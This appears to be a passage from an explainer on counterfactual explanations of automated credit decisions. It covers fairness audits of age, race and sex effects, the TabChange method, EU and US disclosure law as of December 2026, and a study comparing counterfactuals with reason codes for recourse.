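Wachter and colleagues suggest that lenders could let trusted auditors request counterfactuals through a software interface, which would partly avoid the second problem. This requires lenders to keep a copy of each model they have used, because a counterfactual from a newer model wouldn't explain an old decision. An applicant deciding whether to complain still needs to know about their own case.

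One person's counterfactual is limited evidence of discrimination. Wachter and colleagues note that even proof that a decision depended on race doesn't by itself establish illegal discrimination, because the law may allow a justification. They also expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than individual explanations do. An audit should therefore run the same comparison on many people and report the results by group.

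Reading a model's list of features is a poor substitute. Wachter and colleagues cite a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which models that relied mainly on features people considered fair were less accurate and slightly more racially biased.

### Changing one entry leaves the others behind

An audit that changes only the applicant's age from 24 to 40 produces a 40-year-old whose account is still one year old. Suppose 40-year-old customers typically have accounts three years older than those of 24-year-olds. The table shows how many points the applicant gains when the audit changes only age and when it also adds three years to the account's age.

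| Model | Age changed alone | Account adjusted too |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.64 | 1.24 |
| Age column removed | 0 | 0.60 |

Changing age alone measures the model's direct use of age. It would find no effect in the second model, even though account history still gives older customers an advantage. The adjusted comparison detects that advantage but doesn't show that it is unfair, since a lender may have good reason to value a long account history.

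*TabChange* (Dahal, Lei and colleagues, 2026) automates the adjustment. The goal is a row that is natural, meaning that it keeps the usual relationships between features, and as close as possible to the original. The method first calculates the mutual information between the chosen attribute and each other feature, which measures how much one value reveals about the other. If every result is at or below 0.1, the method changes only the attribute, as it does for race in the Adult census data.

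Sex needs more care on the same dataset because it is closely related to a column that records whether someone is a husband or a wife. For such attributes, the method uses an autoencoder. An ordinary conditional autoencoder can take a new value for sex, but its latent code still contains information about the old one, which leads to unnecessary changes. Dahal and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict sex from the code, and train the encoder to make that prediction fail. The decoder then has to rely on the value it receives separately. When that value changes, the decoder should adjust only the features related to sex.

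They compared the method with a conditional autoencoder and a diffusion model on seven datasets. A result counted as a success if it followed patterns found in the data and no other method produced a natural row closer to the original. The table shows the success rates in four of the eleven tests that changed a single attribute.

| Dataset | Attribute | How *TabChange* changed it | *TabChange* | Conditional autoencoder | Diffusion |
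|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Race | Alone | 100% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Adult | Sex | With related features | 63.9% | 32.8% | 4.8% |
| German credit | Age | Alone | 43% | 32% | 10.5% |
| Bank marketing | Age | With related features | 3.8% | 11% | 85.3% |

*TabChange* had the highest success rate in eight of the eleven tests. In five of those eight, it changed only the attribute, which is the smallest possible change and so succeeds whenever the result looks natural. The autoencoder accounts for the other three wins.

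The results for age are weak. On German credit, changing age alone produced an unnatural row for 57% of people, compared with 21% for the conditional autoencoder. The mutual information between age and each other feature was low, so the method adjusted no other features. It may have missed patterns that involve several features together. On bank marketing, almost all of its rows were natural, but their average distance from the originals was 6.66, compared with 2.67 for the diffusion model. The method also handles only categories, so it can move somebody into an older age group but can't change 24 to 40.

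### What would changing race or sex mean?

Which features to adjust is partly a philosophical question. Wachter and colleagues contrast their work with that of Kusner and colleagues, who call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person been of a different race or sex. This definition assumes that the same person could have belonged to another group, and that a causal model can show what else about them would have differed.

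Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann reject that assumption in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020). A causal model treats sex as a trait that exists on its own and affects others, such as occupation and income. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a particular society. If so, a modeler cannot change a person's sex in the model and decide separately which of these features to keep, because the features help define the category.

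The disagreement affects what an audit finds. Suppose women in the data earn less than men, and an audit changes a man's sex to female. If the audit also lowers his income to match, his score falls even if the lender's model never uses sex. A critic could say that the lender is passing on the disadvantage women face in that labor market, and the lender could reply that income is fair to consider. *TabChange* can estimate how much income usually differs, but it can't determine whether the audit should count the difference.

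An auditor can establish that a model uses race or sex directly by showing that its output changes when that entry changes, without settling what race or sex is. For any broader claim, the auditor should list the features they adjusted and give the results with and without the adjustments. Age is less difficult philosophically, because the same person is 24 at one time and 40 at another.

### The law in December 2026

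The main rules on credit decisions in the European Union and the United States differ in how much a lender has to reveal about age, but none of them requires a counterfactual.

| Rules | What an applicant can obtain | Are counterfactuals required? |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU | An explanation of which personal data an automated decision used, and how | No, but the EU's highest court suggests them |
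| Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225, EU | An explanation of an automated credit assessment, and a review by a person | No |
| AI Act, Article 86, EU | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| Regulation B, US | The specific principal reasons for a refusal | No |

The leading case on the GDPR is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low. The company behind the assessment told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this insufficient, and an expert appointed by another Austrian court listed what the company should disclose. The list included her date of birth and sex if the company had used them, the value it assigned to each factor,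 and the mathematical formula.

The ruling requires a company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it "could in particular be appropriate" to state how much different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm alone isn't enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

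A lender that used an applicant's age therefore can't omit it merely because the applicant can't change it. The suggestion about different data isn't limited to data people can change, so a counterfactual about age would fit it. This goes further than Wachter and colleagues expected in 2017, when they argued that the GDPR's right of access covered only general information about a system, not the reasons for a particular decision. The GDPR also restricts automated decisions based on certain sensitive data, which include racial or ethnic origin but not age or sex.

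The Consumer Credit Directive required member states to apply its rules from November 20, 2026. Under Article 18, a consumer whose credit assessment involves automated processing can ask for a clear explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing. They can also give their view and request a review of the decision. Article 6 prohibits discrimination on several grounds, including age, but allows a lender to offer different conditions if it can justify them by objective criteria. An applicant can hardly question that justification without knowing that age affected the decision.

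Article 86 of the AI Act covers adverse decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Article 86 was originally due to take effect on August 2, 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Whether the delay affects Article 86 is debatable, because the article is in a separate chapter on monitoring and market surveillance. The delay makes little difference to most lenders, since the GDPR and the directive already require explanations.

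In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, allows a statistically sound credit-scoring system to use age as long as it doesn't count age against anyone 62 or older. The loan model's penalty for being 24 could therefore be lawful, but a model that favored younger applicants could break the rule when it scored applicants 62 or older.

A lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons, usually no more than four. The official commentary forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. Under the commentary, lenders may choose the reasons by comparing an applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants. For the loan applicant, age ranks first in this comparison, followed by the number of open loans and the age of the account. The lender must disclose all three if they were the principal reasons.

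The commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The applicant's notice could therefore mention age without stating what difference it made. It would also leave out income, although a raise would win approval. A counterfactual about income would provide that advice but omit the actual reasons for the decision, so neither explanation can replace the other.

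### Do counterfactuals help people to reapply?

Lists of reasons may still help some people more than counterfactuals do. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) compares the two in a series of experiments. It cites a survey of more than 100 counterfactual methods, which found that researchers had tested only 21% of them with people.

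Participants acted as career counselors for students who had been refused internships. Each student was rated from 0 to 5 stars in each of four skills, and each course added one star. Participants saw an explanation of the refusal and chose up to four courses from a three-semester schedule. They earned a bonus if the student's new application succeeded. The students were struggling to pay their rent, so the bonus was larger if the student could reapply sooner.

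One explanation was a counterfactual, which gave star ratings that would have led to acceptance. Another was a list of reason codes, which ranked the three most important skills without stating how many stars the student needed. In half the tasks, the schedule allowed students to complete the counterfactual's courses in two semesters. In the rest, those courses took three semesters, but another successful combination took only two. The explanation software had no information about the schedule, just as a lender may not know about an applicant's childcare duties.

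Two further experiments compared reason codes with feature attributions, shown as a bar chart, and with a pair of counterfactuals. Each had 100 to 102 participants after exclusions. The table shows the share of applications that succeeded and the average number of semesters for those that did.

| Experiment | Explanation | Accepted | Semesters when the schedule suited the advice | Semesters when it conflicted |
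|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1 | Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2 | Feature attributions | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2 | Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| 3 | Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

A single counterfactual didn't significantly increase the acceptance rate. When the schedule conflicted with the counterfactual, most participants followed it anyway, and about nine in ten successful plans took three semesters. With reason codes, fewer than half did. Participants who saw the list of reason codes were more likely to skip the top skill if its courses came too late and choose the next one.

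Showing people two counterfactuals instead of reason codes raised the acceptance rate by 16 percentage points, but people still followed the counterfactuals when both were slow. The third experiment also included schedules that suited only one of the two counterfactuals. Most participants then chose the faster one, and successful plans took an average of 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 for reason codes. Offering several options therefore helps if at least one suits the person's circumstances.

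About three quarters of participants in each experiment preferred the alternative to reason codes. They liked the precise targets in counterfactuals, even though those targets could lead to slower plans. A survey of preferences alone would not have revealed this drawback.

The reason codes in these experiments were probably more useful than those in a typical credit notice. They ranked skills by the model's weights, so the top skill was the one where an extra star helped most. A credit notice can rank factors by how far the applicant falls below average, which puts age first for the loan applicant. Cheon and colleagues found that most such lists contained no feature that could lead to approval on its own.

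Participants were also advising imaginary students for a bonus of at most 10 cents per task, so people with their own money at stake might look harder for alternatives. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that real applicants have more circumstances that the software doesn't know about, which would worsen the weakness of counterfactuals.

Every feature in the experiments was a skill that students could improve. The results therefore don't show whether telling people that age counted against them would help them recognize unfair treatment or discourage them from changes that would have worked. The same task could test this if one of the four entries were the student's age and some participants were separately told how it affected the outcome.
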